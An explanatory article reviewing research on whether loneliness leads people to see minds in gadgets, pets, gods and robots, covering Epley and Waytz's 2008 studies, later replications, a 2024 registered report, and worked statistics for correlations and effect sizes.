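# Adam Waytz's research on loneliness and seeing minds in gadgets, gods and pets

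## Why loneliness might lead people to see minds in things

Anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike traits, intentions, feelings or consciousness to something that is not human. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Scott Akalis, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued that loneliness is one of its causes. They proposed that people who feel cut off from others see more of a mind in their gadgets and pets, and believe more strongly in God and other supernatural agents, because a humanlike mind would be company. The same four published a second paper that year, *When We Need a Human*, about pets and other animals.

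Waytz, now at Northwestern University, was then a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Chicago, and Akalis was a doctoral student at Harvard, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. Epley, an assistant professor at Chicago's business school, led the work, and Waytz's publication list has Epley's name first on both papers. Cacioppo, a psychology professor at Chicago, was a leading researcher on loneliness. The idea was the group's, and Waytz's part in it is hard to separate from the others'.

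### What counts as seeing a mind, and what counts as lonely

Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental states such as intention, emotion, free will and consciousness. Someone who thinks a car has a friendly face is anthropomorphizing it, but someone who thinks the car does not want to start is also attributing a mind to it. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) put mental states at the center of anthropomorphism, as does most of the research on loneliness.

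Neither requires a sincere belief. Epley compared this to chocolate shaped like a cockroach, which people won't eat even though they know it is chocolate. Similarly, people who swear at a crashed laptop know it has nothing against them. This makes ratings of mind hard to interpret, because a person who gives a gadget four out of ten for "has a mind of its own" might half believe it or might just be using a figure of speech.

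Measuring belief in God is different from measuring how much mind people see in a gadget. Everyone accepts that an alarm clock exists, but people vary in how much mind they see in it. Believers and unbelievers alike tend to picture God as a being with thoughts and plans, and they differ mostly over whether God exists. The 2008 paper treats stronger belief in God and a more humanlike view of gadgets as two routes to the same end. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but one measurement could change without the other.

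Psychologists treat loneliness as a feeling about one's relationships, which reveals little about how many people are around. *Loneliness and social monitoring* (2020) defines it as a perceived deficit in desired social connection. By this definition, a hermit who wants no company isn't lonely, but a student in a packed dormitory may be severely lonely. Religion in Public's *The Religious are More Lonely?* (2026) similarly notes that people can feel lonely in a crowd or in the wilderness. Chronic loneliness lasts, while induced loneliness is a brief feeling that an experimenter produces, for instance with a sad film clip. Both differ from the desire to connect, which means wanting company, support or someone to talk to right now. A lonely person may have stopped wanting these things, and a person with plenty of friends may want them badly on a bad evening.

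### The three-factor theory

The 2008 papers grew out of a theory of anthropomorphism that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human* (2007). Epley and Waytz both think David Hume overstated the habit when he wrote in 1757 of a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves." People anthropomorphize inconsistently, as in Epley's example, from Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, of a driver who on most days simply presses the pedal but on others pats the dashboard and pleads with the car. The theory seeks to explain why anthropomorphism varies across occasions, objects and people, using one factor about what people know and two about what they want.

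Clocky is an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when it goes off, so the sleeper has to get up and chase it. It makes a good example because hardly anyone would seriously call it conscious.

The part about knowledge is *elicited agent knowledge*, which is what a person knows about humans and applies to something else. People know humans, and especially themselves, better than they know anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about things they understand poorly. The knowledge must be accessible (it comes to mind) and applicable (it seems to fit). A clock that rolls away when you reach for it moves rather like a child avoiding a bath, so "it's hiding from me" comes easily. A face or a voice would make the thought come more easily still. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a paper on human–robot interaction, lists voice, gesture and bodily resemblance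 among the features that have this effect for robots. Knowing how the thing actually works should weaken the effect. An engineer who has seen Clocky's motor has something better than human nature to reason from, and Waytz makes a similar point about young city children, who reason about animals from what they know of humans before they have learned much biology.

*Effectance motivation* is the desire to understand and predict one's surroundings. Waytz offers several reasons why seeing a mind in something might help with this, and they can all hold at once. An intention ties scattered movements into a pattern, and whoever knows what a thing wants can guess what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described the method, which is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.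 Someone looking for Clocky in the morning might reason that it wants to get away and "knows" they are by the bed, so it will be behind the wardrobe. That is false as mechanics, but it tells the sleeper where to look. If the theory is right about effectance motivation, a clock that rolls off in a new direction every day should seem to have more of a mind than one that always stops against the same table leg, and people with a strong need for control should see more mind in both.

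The remaining factor, *sociality motivation*, is the desire for social contact, and it is the part of the theory that concerns loneliness. Someone who will speak to nobody all day might like to think that Clocky is teasing them, whereas someone whose partner is asleep beside them needs it only to tell the time. In an interview, Nesterak's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley compared this desire to hunger. Just as hungry people look for food, he said, lonely people look for contact, and when no suitable person is available, loneliness "lowers your threshold" for taking something mindless to be mindful. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism both among people who are lonely by disposition and among those whom circumstances, such as a break-up, have just made lonely. Conversely, plenty of connection might make people overlook minds that are there, and the 2008 team speculated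 that socially well-connected people may be readier to see members of other groups as less than human.

People draw on elicited agent knowledge to imagine Clocky's mind, which is why the mind they see is a human one. The two motives affect how readily they do this. It seems to follow that the motives have more effect when an object acts somewhat like a person, so a lonely owner is more likely to see a mind in a clock that runs and squeals than in a paperclip. One motive can also substitute for the other. An owner who isn't lonely may still see a mind in an erratic clock because they want to know where it has gone, and a lonely owner may see one in a clock that behaves predictably.

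This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because any of the three factors can produce the same remark about the same clock. If lonely people attribute more mind to gadgets, it may be because they want company. But they may also feel less in control of their lives, and effectance motivation would then predict the same result.

An earlier step in the argument is weaker. Researchers cannot observe sociality motivation directly, so they measure loneliness and use it as a proxy for the desire for contact. *Loneliness and social monitoring* gives reason to doubt that proxy, although the hunger analogy makes it seem safe. The paper reports that loneliness is more strongly associated with avoiding people than with approaching them. A defender of the theory could answer that this is why a lonely person would turn to a clock or a cat, since neither can reject an invitation. That may be true,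 but it is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence. It is also a reason to ask people about their desire to connect as well as their loneliness.

Researchers still use the theory, and now apply it to machines that can converse, including companion chatbots (programs for friendship, romance or emotional support). *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) uses it as its framework.

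### Inferential reproduction

The phrase "inferential reproduction" in the 2008 paper's title refers to the process that sociality motivation is supposed to start. Lonely people cannot produce a friend at will, but they can infer a humanlike mind in something already around them, or believe more firmly in a being who is always there, and in that sense make company by inference. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Till Malfunction Do Us Part* (2008), the psychologists called this "inventing humanlike agents in their environment to serve as potential sources of connection." They also playfully cited a James Weldon Johnson poem in which God, feeling lonely, decides to make a world, suggesting that psychologists might think Johnson had it backward.

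"Inventing" is a strong word, because the clock is real and does run away, and most dogs probably do have feelings of some sort. The person adds an interpretation, and the hypothesis is that a wish for connection biases it. Inferential reproduction therefore combines two ideas, that lonely people infer more mind and that they do so *in order to* feel connected. Evidence for the first doesn't necessarily support the second. A study can get better evidence of the motive by looking at which traits people pick. If lonely owners want company, they should find their dogs more sympathetic and considerate, but there is no obvious reason they should also find them more cunning.

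### Seeking company, seeing minds, taking comfort

People who discuss this research tend to confuse three claims. The first is that lonely people *seek* nonhuman company, such as by getting a dog or talking to the radio. The second is that they *see* more mind in the dog or the radio than other people do. The third is that the company *comforts* them and makes them less lonely.

People can seek company from something nonhuman, see a mind in it, or take comfort from it without doing the other two. A widower may buy a dog for company without attributing more of a mind to it than its breeder does. A lonely tenant may be convinced that the boiler is spiteful and get no comfort from it. A warm cat on the lap may comfort someone who has no view on whether cats are conscious.

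The 2008 papers tested whether loneliness leads people to see minds in things and to believe in supernatural agents. In the discussion section, which Mind Hacks' *Solitude conjures imaginary companions* reproduces, the psychologists distinguish between seeking companionship from nonhuman agents and changing how one conceives of those agents, and they say their work concerns the second. They did not measure whether anyone felt better afterward, though the head of Chicago's student counseling service told the Chicago Maroon that the research "seems to show that it can be helpful and healthy to anthropomorphize." World Economic Forum's *In a connected world, people are feeling lonelier* (2017) describes four later experiments by other researchers on whether humanlike products can meet needs that people usually meet with one another, and what the drawbacks are. Waytz has raised a parallel question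 about effectance motivation, whether seeing a mind in a thing gives people real mastery over it or only the feeling of mastery.

### How researchers test the claim

Researchers measure loneliness by asking people about it. The political scientists at Religion in Public used three common questions about how often people feel that they lack companionship, are left out, or are isolated from others. Each has five possible answers, from "never" to "very often." If these are scored from 0 to 4, a person who scores 2, 3 and 1 has an average of 2, which becomes 0.5 on a scale from 0 (never lonely) to 1 (very often lonely). None of the questions contains the word "lonely," which is probably wise because, as The American Interest (2010) reported, Cacioppo observed that people cannot say "I'm lonely" without shame. Even with this wording, some people will understate their loneliness.

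With a loneliness score and a mind-attribution score for each person, a researcher can calculate a correlation coefficient, usually written *r*. Express each score as its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread); multiply each person's two results together; and take the mean of the products:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\text{lonely},i}\; z_{\text{mind},i}$$

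The correlation coefficient, *r*, lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if lonelier people tend to see more mind, negative if they tend to see less, and zero if there is no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the two scores have in common, so an *r* of 0.5 means 25 percent and an *r* of 0.1 means only 1 percent. Small samples can also produce large coefficients by chance. With 25 people and no true relation, *r* will often reach 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction, and about one time in twenty it will exceed 0.4. With 900 people, the one-in-twenty limit is below 0.07.

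Even a strong correlation doesn't show what causes what. Loneliness might make people see minds in gadgets, a life spent among gadgets might make people lonely, or some third trait might cause both. Experimenters address this by randomly assigning people to treatments, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. In one of Waytz's studies of effectance motivation, for example, everyone watched videos of a robot, but only a randomly chosen group would be paid for predicting what it did. If such groups differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

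Researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of loneliness, so they induce it for a few minutes and have to assume that the passing feeling works like the lasting condition. They also have to show that the treatment made people lonely in particular. A gloomy film may leave viewers sad or frightened, so a good design includes a comparison group with some other unpleasant feeling.

A registered report guards against a different weakness, selective reporting. A team that measures many things can report only the one that worked, and a journal can reject a study because it found no effect. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the analysis plan before the team collects any data, and the journal or reviewing body commits to accepting the finished paper if the team follows the plan, whatever the result. Chambers (2022), in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated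 with anthropomorphism?*, announced the acceptance of one such plan, for a new test of the 2008 team's proposed link between loneliness and anthropomorphism.

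## Are lonelier people more likely to see minds in gadgets and pets?

The plan Chambers accepted in 2022 was for a new version of a very small study. In Study 1 of *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, 20 volunteers answered three questions about loneliness in an online survey, read descriptions of four gadgets, and rated how far each had humanlike qualities such as free will. The gadgets included Clocky and a pillow that Gizmodo, covering a later repeat of the study, described as body-shaped and programmable to hug its owner. Lonelier volunteers rated the gadgets as more humanlike.

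In a study of only 20 people, *r* has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size would find a significant correlation about one time in eight, and its estimate would then be more than twice the true figure.

Suppose that 20 people's scores give an *r* of 0.53. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with such a result. Because *r* cannot go above 1, its errors are lopsided, so statisticians first convert it to a scale on which they are roughly symmetrical:

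$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation of 0.53 among 20 people is some evidence that loneliness and the humanlike ratings are linked, but almost none about how strong the link is. The 95 percent confidence interval for *r* runs from 0.11 to 0.79 (Fisher's *z* = 0.59, standard error = 1/√17, or 0.24). Loneliness and the ratings would share about 1 percent of their variation at the bottom of that range and about 62 percent at the top.

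### Considerate dogs

In their other 2008 paper, *When We Need a Human*, Epley and colleagues asked the same question about pets that people knew well. Again, people who were lonely by disposition were more likely to anthropomorphize. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reports that people who felt more disconnected rated pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic.

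A wish for company should produce that pattern, but so could the dog's actual behavior. A lonely owner may spend more hours with the dog, and a dog that spends all day with one person may really be more attentive to them. Nobody has an independent measure of how considerate a dog is, so a rating can't show whether the owner is imagining things or has been watching closely.

Study 2 of the same paper was about effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict. People with a stable need for control were more likely to anthropomorphize animals that seemed unpredictable. This supports the three-factor theory, but it also makes the link with loneliness harder to interpret, because lonely people may feel less in control of their lives. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to measure both in the same people, rather than in separate studies, and see whether loneliness still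 makes a difference among those with an equal need for control.

Later evidence gives some support to the finding about animals. According to Neuroscience News' *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People*, socially isolated people were more likely to see animals as conscious or emotional beings, and so were people who grew up in cities. The city result fits Waytz's point about young city children. However, isolation isn't the same as loneliness, and isolated people may also hear less often what others think animals can feel.

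### Thinking about someone close

A separate group at McGill University repeated the gadget study with 178 participants, nearly nine times as many as the original. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) again found that lonelier participants saw more humanlike traits in the gadgets. Vice reported that participants rated both social qualities, such as "having a mind of its own," and nonsocial ones, such as efficiency. The nonsocial ratings are useful because some people give high numbers to everything, and if lonely people did that, they would also rate Clocky as unusually efficient.

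In a sample of 178, a correlation of only about 0.15 is statistically significant. The McGill result therefore supports the direction of the 2008 finding, but the link could be much weaker than one a study of 20 people could have reliably detected.

The McGill psychologists also ran an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. Participants first filled in questionnaires on loneliness, self-esteem, the need to belong and attachment. Some then thought of someone important to them whom they could trust, listed six of that person's traits, imagined being with them, and wrote a few sentences about how it felt. The others did the same exercise about an acquaintance. Everyone then rated the four gadgets. Those who had thought about someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less.

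The comparison group was well chosen. Both groups had just spent several minutes thinking about a human being, so knowledge about humans should have been equally fresh in their minds, and the difference probably came from the closeness of the relationship. But the experiment had no group that rated the gadgets without first thinking about a person, so the result could mean that remembering a loved one lowers anthropomorphism or that thinking about an acquaintance raises it. Writing about a loved one is also pleasant, and a better mood might have some effect by itself. The psychologists took the result as support for the idea that the need to belong helps cause anthropomorphism. That is the most likely explanation, though the result concerns a need that changes within minutes, not chronic loneliness.

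In the questionnaires, attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. People high in attachment anxiety badly want closeness, worry that others will abandon them, and watch constantly for social cues. Attachment avoidance, in which people keep others at a distance, was not linked to anthropomorphism. Bartz concluded that an "intense need" to find sources of support may drive anthropomorphism. Such a need would fit Epley's comparison with hunger better than loneliness does, because lonely people don't always want company.

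However, attachment anxiety combines several things, including a wish for closeness and a habit of watching people for signs of displeasure. Someone with that habit might also be quick to see a mood in an alarm clock, without wanting anything from it. Both traits would produce a higher score for Clocky, and the McGill results do not separate them.

### The registered report

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, carried out the plan from 2022. They recruited Americans through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 885 after exclusions. Participants rated the gadgets and also answered the questions about pets and supernatural beings from the 2008 team's experiments. Xiao and colleagues checked whether people who were already lonelier gave different answers, without trying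 to make anyone lonely. They found "weak-to-no empirical support" for the original link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism.

The study was larger than the original and better protected against selective reporting. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, certified that none of the data existed until after the plan was accepted. The team used a longer loneliness scale that included the three original questions, added attention checks, and put the questionnaires in random order. In 2008 the loneliness questions had come first, so volunteers had just been thinking about how lonely they were when they were asked about a pillow that hugs. John Protzko, a psychologist who reviewed the plan, thought the changes improved the study but called them "deviations nonetheless." He asked the team to report separate results for the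 original three questions and for people who got the original order, which would show whether the changes mattered.

With 885 people, the standard error is 1/√882, or 0.034, so an estimate near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.07. A study of this size would almost certainly detect a true correlation as small as 0.2 between loneliness and anthropomorphism scores in this population. The whole range around zero also lies below 0.11, the bottom of the range for an *r* of 0.53 in a sample of 20 people. A correlation large enough to have been significant in the 2008 study is therefore very unlikely among Americans of this kind, and the first estimate was probably far too high.

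The calculation covers only chance differences in who is in a sample. It can't show whether the first 20 volunteers were a fluke or the link was real in 2008 and has since faded. It also applies to correlations between questionnaire scores, which may be poor measures of what people think.

That last problem is serious here because many participants gave the lowest possible ratings, which psychologists call floor responses. If nine people in ten say that Clocky has no free will, those nine get the same score however lonely they are, and only the tenth can contribute to a correlation. Protzko called the low scores the biggest concern about the finished study and wanted to compare them with the 2008 scores. In the *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, the replication team explained that this was impossible because the 2008 paper gave no average ratings for the gadgets. Perhaps the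 original volunteers were more willing to see a mind in Clocky, or most of them also chose the bottom of the scale and a few lonely ones did not. With 20 people, two or three unusual volunteers could produce a large correlation.

The scores for different kinds of thing were also only weakly related to one another. The 2008 title grouped gadgets, gods and greyhounds, which suggested that one tendency lay behind all three. If people who see a rich mind in a dog are not especially likely to see one in a clock, there may be no general tendency for loneliness to increase. Evidence about pets would then apply only to pets, and the failure with gadgets would be little evidence against an effect with pets. The replication team concluded that "it pays to validate measures before using them."

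Another association was clearer. The more controllable people thought a gadget was, the less they anthropomorphized it. Effectance motivation predicts this, which suggests that the theory's claim about understanding and prediction may be better supported than its claim about loneliness. But some of the association may reflect only figures of speech, as when people say that a shopping cart that won't go straight has a mind of its own.

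People who believed more strongly in free will also believed more strongly in supernatural beings and saw those beings as more humanlike. Protzko, a reviewer, had warned about the second result because one of the questions about humanlike traits asked whether the being has free will, and a person who thinks free will is everywhere will naturally say yes. When the team resisted an analysis without that question, Protzko asked for it as an addition and offered to let them attribute it to "this lone reviewer's concern," a compromise Chambers thought sensible. The overlap in wording can't explain why believers in free will were also more likely to believe that supernatural beings exist. Xiao and colleagues speculate that people who believe in such beings tend not to think of the world as a mechanism.

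### Has Clocky gone out of date?

The replication team used the 2008 gadgets, and Protzko foresaw that critics would object. When a replication finds nothing, the same critic can say that times have changed if the team kept the old materials, or that it was not a replication if the team updated them. Protzko called this "a trap, laid by researchers desperate to vilify any nonsignificant replication," and urged the team to protest loudly.

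The team responded more mildly, accepting that the old gadgets might have contributed to the failure and that both objections can be legitimate. But they disliked that critics usually raise such objections once they know the result, and seldom discount a successful replication because its materials were old. The team proposed that researchers collect many replications and compare those that updated their materials with those that did not.

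They are right to be suspicious of an objection made afterward, but this one is worth considering. Under the three-factor theory, a strange and unpredictable device should seem to have more of a mind than a familiar one. Participants in the 2024 study, who took part after December 2022, may have found a rolling clock less remarkable than people did in 2008. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to either the original gadgets or current ones.

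Two facts count against the gadgets' age as the main explanation. The McGill group found the correlation with Clocky in 2016, when it was already eight years older than in the original study, so the gadgets would have had to lose most of their effect after that. The registered report also covered pets and supernatural beings, which have not become dated, and lonelier people did not clearly see more of a mind in them either.

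### Wanting company or fearing rejection

A Chinese study found a link, though not quite the one the 2008 team had in mind, while the American study had found little or none. Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, gave 217 adults an eight-question loneliness scale and a questionnaire about anthropomorphism in daily life. Loneliness correlated with present-day anthropomorphism at 0.22, with a range of roughly 0.09 to 0.35 by the formula above. Among 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14, the correlation was 0.21. The researchers were mainly interested in autistic traits, which correlated with both loneliness and anthropomorphism, but among the adults loneliness still predicted present-day anthropomorphism after they accounted for those traits.

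The four questions about the present all concern things that seem to be acting against the person, such as a printer that is "being deliberately awkward" or hostile weather. Loneliness therefore went with seeing spite in things, which would not provide company. In the same questionnaire, adults also answer questions about their childhood, including whether they worried that their toys would feel lonely. These kinder memories had no correlation with loneliness among the adults and a weak one among the adolescents.

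Gao and colleagues also asked another 214 adults what they wanted from other people, and used regression to estimate what each trait predicted with the others held constant. Fear of criticism and rejection predicted present-day anthropomorphism with a standardized coefficient of 0.28, so people one standard deviation higher in fear scored, on average, 0.28 standard deviations higher in anthropomorphism. The coefficients for enjoying company and the need to belong were close to zero, but enjoying company predicted kindness to toys in childhood, with a coefficient of 0.42.

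This fits poorly with sociality motivation. If lonely people see minds because they want company, the wish for company should predict the minds they see, but in these adults it did so only for remembered toys. Fear of rejection is also part of attachment anxiety, the strongest predictor in the McGill study, so vigilance may explain more of both results than the wish for company does. However, the questionnaire didn't let adults report a friendly printer, so it can't show that lonely people see more hostile minds than kind ones. A study that measured both would be a much better test.

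Having more people around did not reduce anthropomorphism either. Adults in the Chinese study who had regular contact with more people scored higher on the whole questionnaire, mainly because of the childhood questions. The psychologists Jianning Dang and Li Liu titled a paper *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism*, which is the opposite of what the loneliness hypothesis would predict. PsyPost notes that participants in all three of their studies only imagined robots, from pictures, descriptions or a very short video. The gadget studies have the same weakness, since their participants only read about the gadgets.

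In the pilot study *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, people aged 75 and over who lived alone kept a voice assistant for eight weeks. Their loneliness at the start was the main predictor of whether they greeted the device with friendly phrases. The researchers took this as a sign that lonelier people treat the device as human. But a person can greet a device just to have something to greet, without believing it has a mind.

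## Does making people feel lonely change what they see?

Nearly all of the evidence so far is correlational, and a correlation can mislead even about the direction of an effect. *Why Do You Believe in God?* describes a survey of 155 adults outside the United States in which lonelier people reported less religious and spiritual belief (*r* = −0.26). If loneliness caused that difference, it would weaken faith, the reverse of what Epley and colleagues proposed. But religion may keep people from becoming lonely, since many believers belong to congregations, which provide company. People who were more depressed also believed less, and depression might both isolate people and weaken their faith. A lonely evening could still push a believer toward God without the correlation showing it.

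A more direct test is to make randomly chosen people feel lonely and compare them with the rest. The 2008 team did this in Studies 2 and 3 of *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*.

### A forecast of life alone

In Study 2, 99 University of Chicago students filled in a personality questionnaire. The experimenters told them a computer would use their answers to predict their future lives, but the predictions were false. Half the students read that they would "end up alone" and the other half that they would have "rewarding relationships," according to the Chicago Maroon. All the students then rated their belief in God, angels, ghosts, the devil, miracles and curses. Those who had read that they would end up alone reported stronger belief than the others.

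People differ in religious belief far more than a few sentences about the future could change them, so one group might have contained more believers by chance. The students had also rated their belief before the forecast, which helps with this problem. If *ρ* is the correlation between the earlier and later ratings, and *n* is the number of people in each group, the smallest significant difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is roughly

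$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\;\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With 50 people per group and no earlier ratings, the groups have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. If people also gave ratings before the experiment, and the two ratings correlate at 0.9, which is plausible for something as stable as religious belief, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations is enough.

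The earlier ratings also indicate whose belief changed. Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural* reports that students who already believed in God believed more strongly after receiving the lonely forecast. Epley told the site not to expect sudden conversions, and the paper concluded only that disconnection "may nudge religious belief." The 2008 team's phrase about "inventing" humanlike agents is therefore too strong for this result, because these students already believed in God.

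No group in Study 2 received a neutral forecast, so some of the gap may have come from the cheerful forecast lowering belief. The bleak forecast may also have made students with friends nearby feel worried, insulted or sad about a solitary old age without making them feel lonely now, so any other bad news might have had the same effect.

### Three film clips

Study 3 tested whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect as loneliness. Fifty-seven Harvard students each watched one of three film clips and tried to empathize with the main character. The experimenters used *Cast Away*, in which Tom Hanks plays a man stranded on an island, to make viewers feel isolated. They used the thriller *The Silence of the Lambs* to frighten them and the baseball comedy *Major League* to do neither.

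Everyone then described a pet they owned or knew well by choosing three traits from a list of 14. Some traits, such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic," concerned social connection, while others, such as "aggressive" and "energetic," did not. Because students could choose only three, nobody could get a high score just by agreeing with everything. The students also rated their supernatural beliefs and looked for faces in inkblots.

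Viewers of *Cast Away* chose more of the social traits and reported stronger belief in the supernatural than the other two groups. The frightening clip had no such effect. Epley told the Chicago Maroon that there was "something special about loneliness."

The main statistical test asked whether the films affected the three measures (pet traits, beliefs and faces) in different ways. A later replication project's data, hosted by the software site R-universe, give the result as *F*(4, 108) = 3.67, with a *p*-value of 0.01. *F* compares the differences the researchers are testing with the unexplained variation among people. The usual measure of effect size here, partial eta squared, is the tested differences' share of the two combined:

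$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F \times df_1}{F \times df_1 + df_2} = \frac{3.67 \times 4}{3.67 \times 4 + 108} \approx 0.12$$

The two *df* values are the numbers in brackets after *F*. Because the share is never negative, it would average about 0.04 in a study of this size even if the films had no effect.

Xiao and colleagues complained in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that the 2008 paper does not make the group sizes clear, but if the groups were equal, 19 students saw each film. Two groups of that size have to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the difference to be significant, so any significant effect was likely to be an overestimate, as in the gadget study.

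The psychologists Sandstrom and Dunn repeated Study 3 with 78 people and did not find the effect, a result they called "extremely surprising." Their *F* was 0.58, with a *p*-value of 0.68 and a partial eta squared of 0.02, which is slightly less than chance alone would produce on average. They had chosen a sample large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. Participants wore headphones instead of listening through good speakers and saw four inkblots to a page instead of one, but Sandstrom and Dunn did not expect either change to matter.

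Sandstrom and Dunn's experiment was part of the Open Science Collaboration's project to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* reports that the repeats found effects half as large as the originals, on average. If the effect of *Cast Away* was also much smaller than it first appeared, Sandstrom and Dunn had less than a 95 percent chance of detecting it. With about 26 people per film, a comparison of two groups would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations less than one time in five. Their result is good evidence against an effect as large as the 2008 team reported, but weak evidence against a small one.

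### Fear, sadness and a volleyball

Even if its result is sound, Study 3 does not show that loneliness was the cause. The fear clip makes it unlikely that every bad feeling would have the same effect. But fear makes people tense and alert, whereas loneliness is closer to sadness, so a clip about an illness or a bereavement would have been a better comparison.

*Cast Away* was also an awkward choice, because its hero gives a volleyball a face, names it Wilson and talks to it for much of the film. If Wilson was in the clip, the experimenters had shown viewers an example of anthropomorphism just before measuring it. If not, students who knew the film might have thought of Wilson anyway. In the three-factor theory's terms, the clip could have brought knowledge about humans to mind (elicited agent knowledge) without making anyone want company. Study 2 avoided this problem by using a written forecast,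 but it included no questions about pets.

A lonely mood might also change which memories of a pet come to mind. Someone who feels alone may remember the night the dog lay down beside them and forget the afternoon it chased the mail carrier. The owner could then call the dog "sympathetic" because of a real memory, without seeing any more of a mind in it than before.

### Believing in God and picturing God's mind

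The experiments on gods measured how strongly people believed, which can change without any change in how much of a mind they think God has. The ratings cannot show whether people believed more strongly because belief gives lonely people a humanlike companion, as the 2008 team proposed, or for the simpler reason that people who have had bad news want comfort and religion offers it.

Religion can comfort people in ways that have little to do with company, such as promising justice or an afterlife. In-Mind's *Death and deities* discusses research on religious belief as a buffer against the fear of death. Study 3 gives some reason to doubt that such comfort explains the whole result, because people who watched *The Silence of the Lambs*, which is full of death, did not report stronger belief.

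A wish for comfort that is specific to loneliness is harder to rule out. A believer who feels alone might turn to God as they might phone an old friend, without coming to see more of a mind in either. *Belief and Belongingness*, a thesis from North Dakota State University, examines the similar idea that people seek out supernatural agents as "social surrogates," and includes preliminary evidence linking both loneliness and the need to belong with supernatural belief. A wish for comfort may well explain the result of Study 2. If so, the result is evidence that lonely people seek nonhuman company, not that they see more of a mind in it.

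Looking at the beliefs on the list separately, rather than averaging them, could help to distinguish these explanations. God and angels might be good company, but the devil is not, and miracles and curses are not beings. A wish for comfort should strengthen belief in miracles more than belief in the devil, whereas a tendency to see minds everywhere should do the opposite.

It would be better still to ask people separately whether a being exists and what it is like. Xiao and colleagues did this, but they did not induce loneliness. Some evidence also suggests that belief does not depend much on how people think about minds. Three of the studies in *Why Do You Believe in God?* measured mentalizing, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and found no positive association with religious belief.

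### Robots

Robots make a cleaner test of whether loneliness changes the mind people see, because nobody doubts that a robot exists, and a robot's owner, unlike a dog's, cannot plausibly claim to have noticed real sympathy in it.

The earliest result favored the theory. Eyssel and Reich (2013), in *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, found that inducing loneliness made people anthropomorphize FloBi, a robot head with a cartoonish face, more. The result was promising, but it came from a two-page conference paper and needed a fuller test.

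Dang and Liu's *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports three studies with 599 people in total. In the first, they made some participants feel connected and others disconnected, and included a control group. The connected group anthropomorphized robots more than the other two groups, according to NextShark's *Socially connected people are likelier to see robots as having human traits*. This is the opposite of the predicted effect. If people see minds to make up for missing company, the disconnected group should have anthropomorphized robots the most.

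Dang and Liu propose that people anthropomorphize to explore the social world. They argue that feeling secure gives people the confidence to be curious about a robot, and that this curiosity makes the robot seem more humanlike. In their second study, people who were more interested in interacting with robots anthropomorphized them more. In the third, participants received false feedback about their own interest, and those led to think they were interested anthropomorphized more. Testing each link in the causal chain separately is sensible, but participants who have just been told they are keen on robots may give warmer answers simply to be consistent.

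The McGill experiment in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found that thinking about someone close lowered anthropomorphism. The two results may be compatible, because the McGill participants rated gadgets. Curiosity about meeting someone new might extend to a robot with a face, but probably not to a gadget like an alarm clock.

*Lonely Minds and Robotic Bonds* (Leichtmann, Gollob and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 558 people in total. Loneliness had no effect on how people saw a robot in an online video, but in two field studies, where people encountered a robot in person, lonelier people anthropomorphized it more. The field studies linked this to loneliness that people already felt, so, as with the gadget surveys, it is unclear whether loneliness caused the difference.

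### Why the results conflict

Some of the treatments may have been too weak to make people feel lonely, but that would not explain all the results. Chambers noted that later research had produced mixed results, particularly on whether the experimental interventions worked. A few minutes of film may leave a student thinking about the film, and a student who doubts that a computer can predict their love life will not feel lonely because of its prediction. But a treatment that does not work should produce no difference between groups, and Dang and Liu found a difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The registered report also found little or no link, and it used people's existing loneliness, so it needed no treatment.

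Small samples probably explain more. If the first study overestimated the effect, that would explain why it found a clear result with 57 students and a later study found none with 78. It would not by itself explain why Dang and Liu found the opposite effect, though chance could have contributed to that too.

The contrast between video and real encounters is more interesting because the theory could explain it. The wish for company might affect only how people see a robot in the same room, since a robot in a video can't keep them company. However, the original gadget study found its correlation using written descriptions, which offer even less company than a video. The participants may also have differed. Loneliness tends to make people avoid others, so the lonely people who take part in a field study may be the ones who still want contact, while an online survey would also reach those who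 have given up on it.

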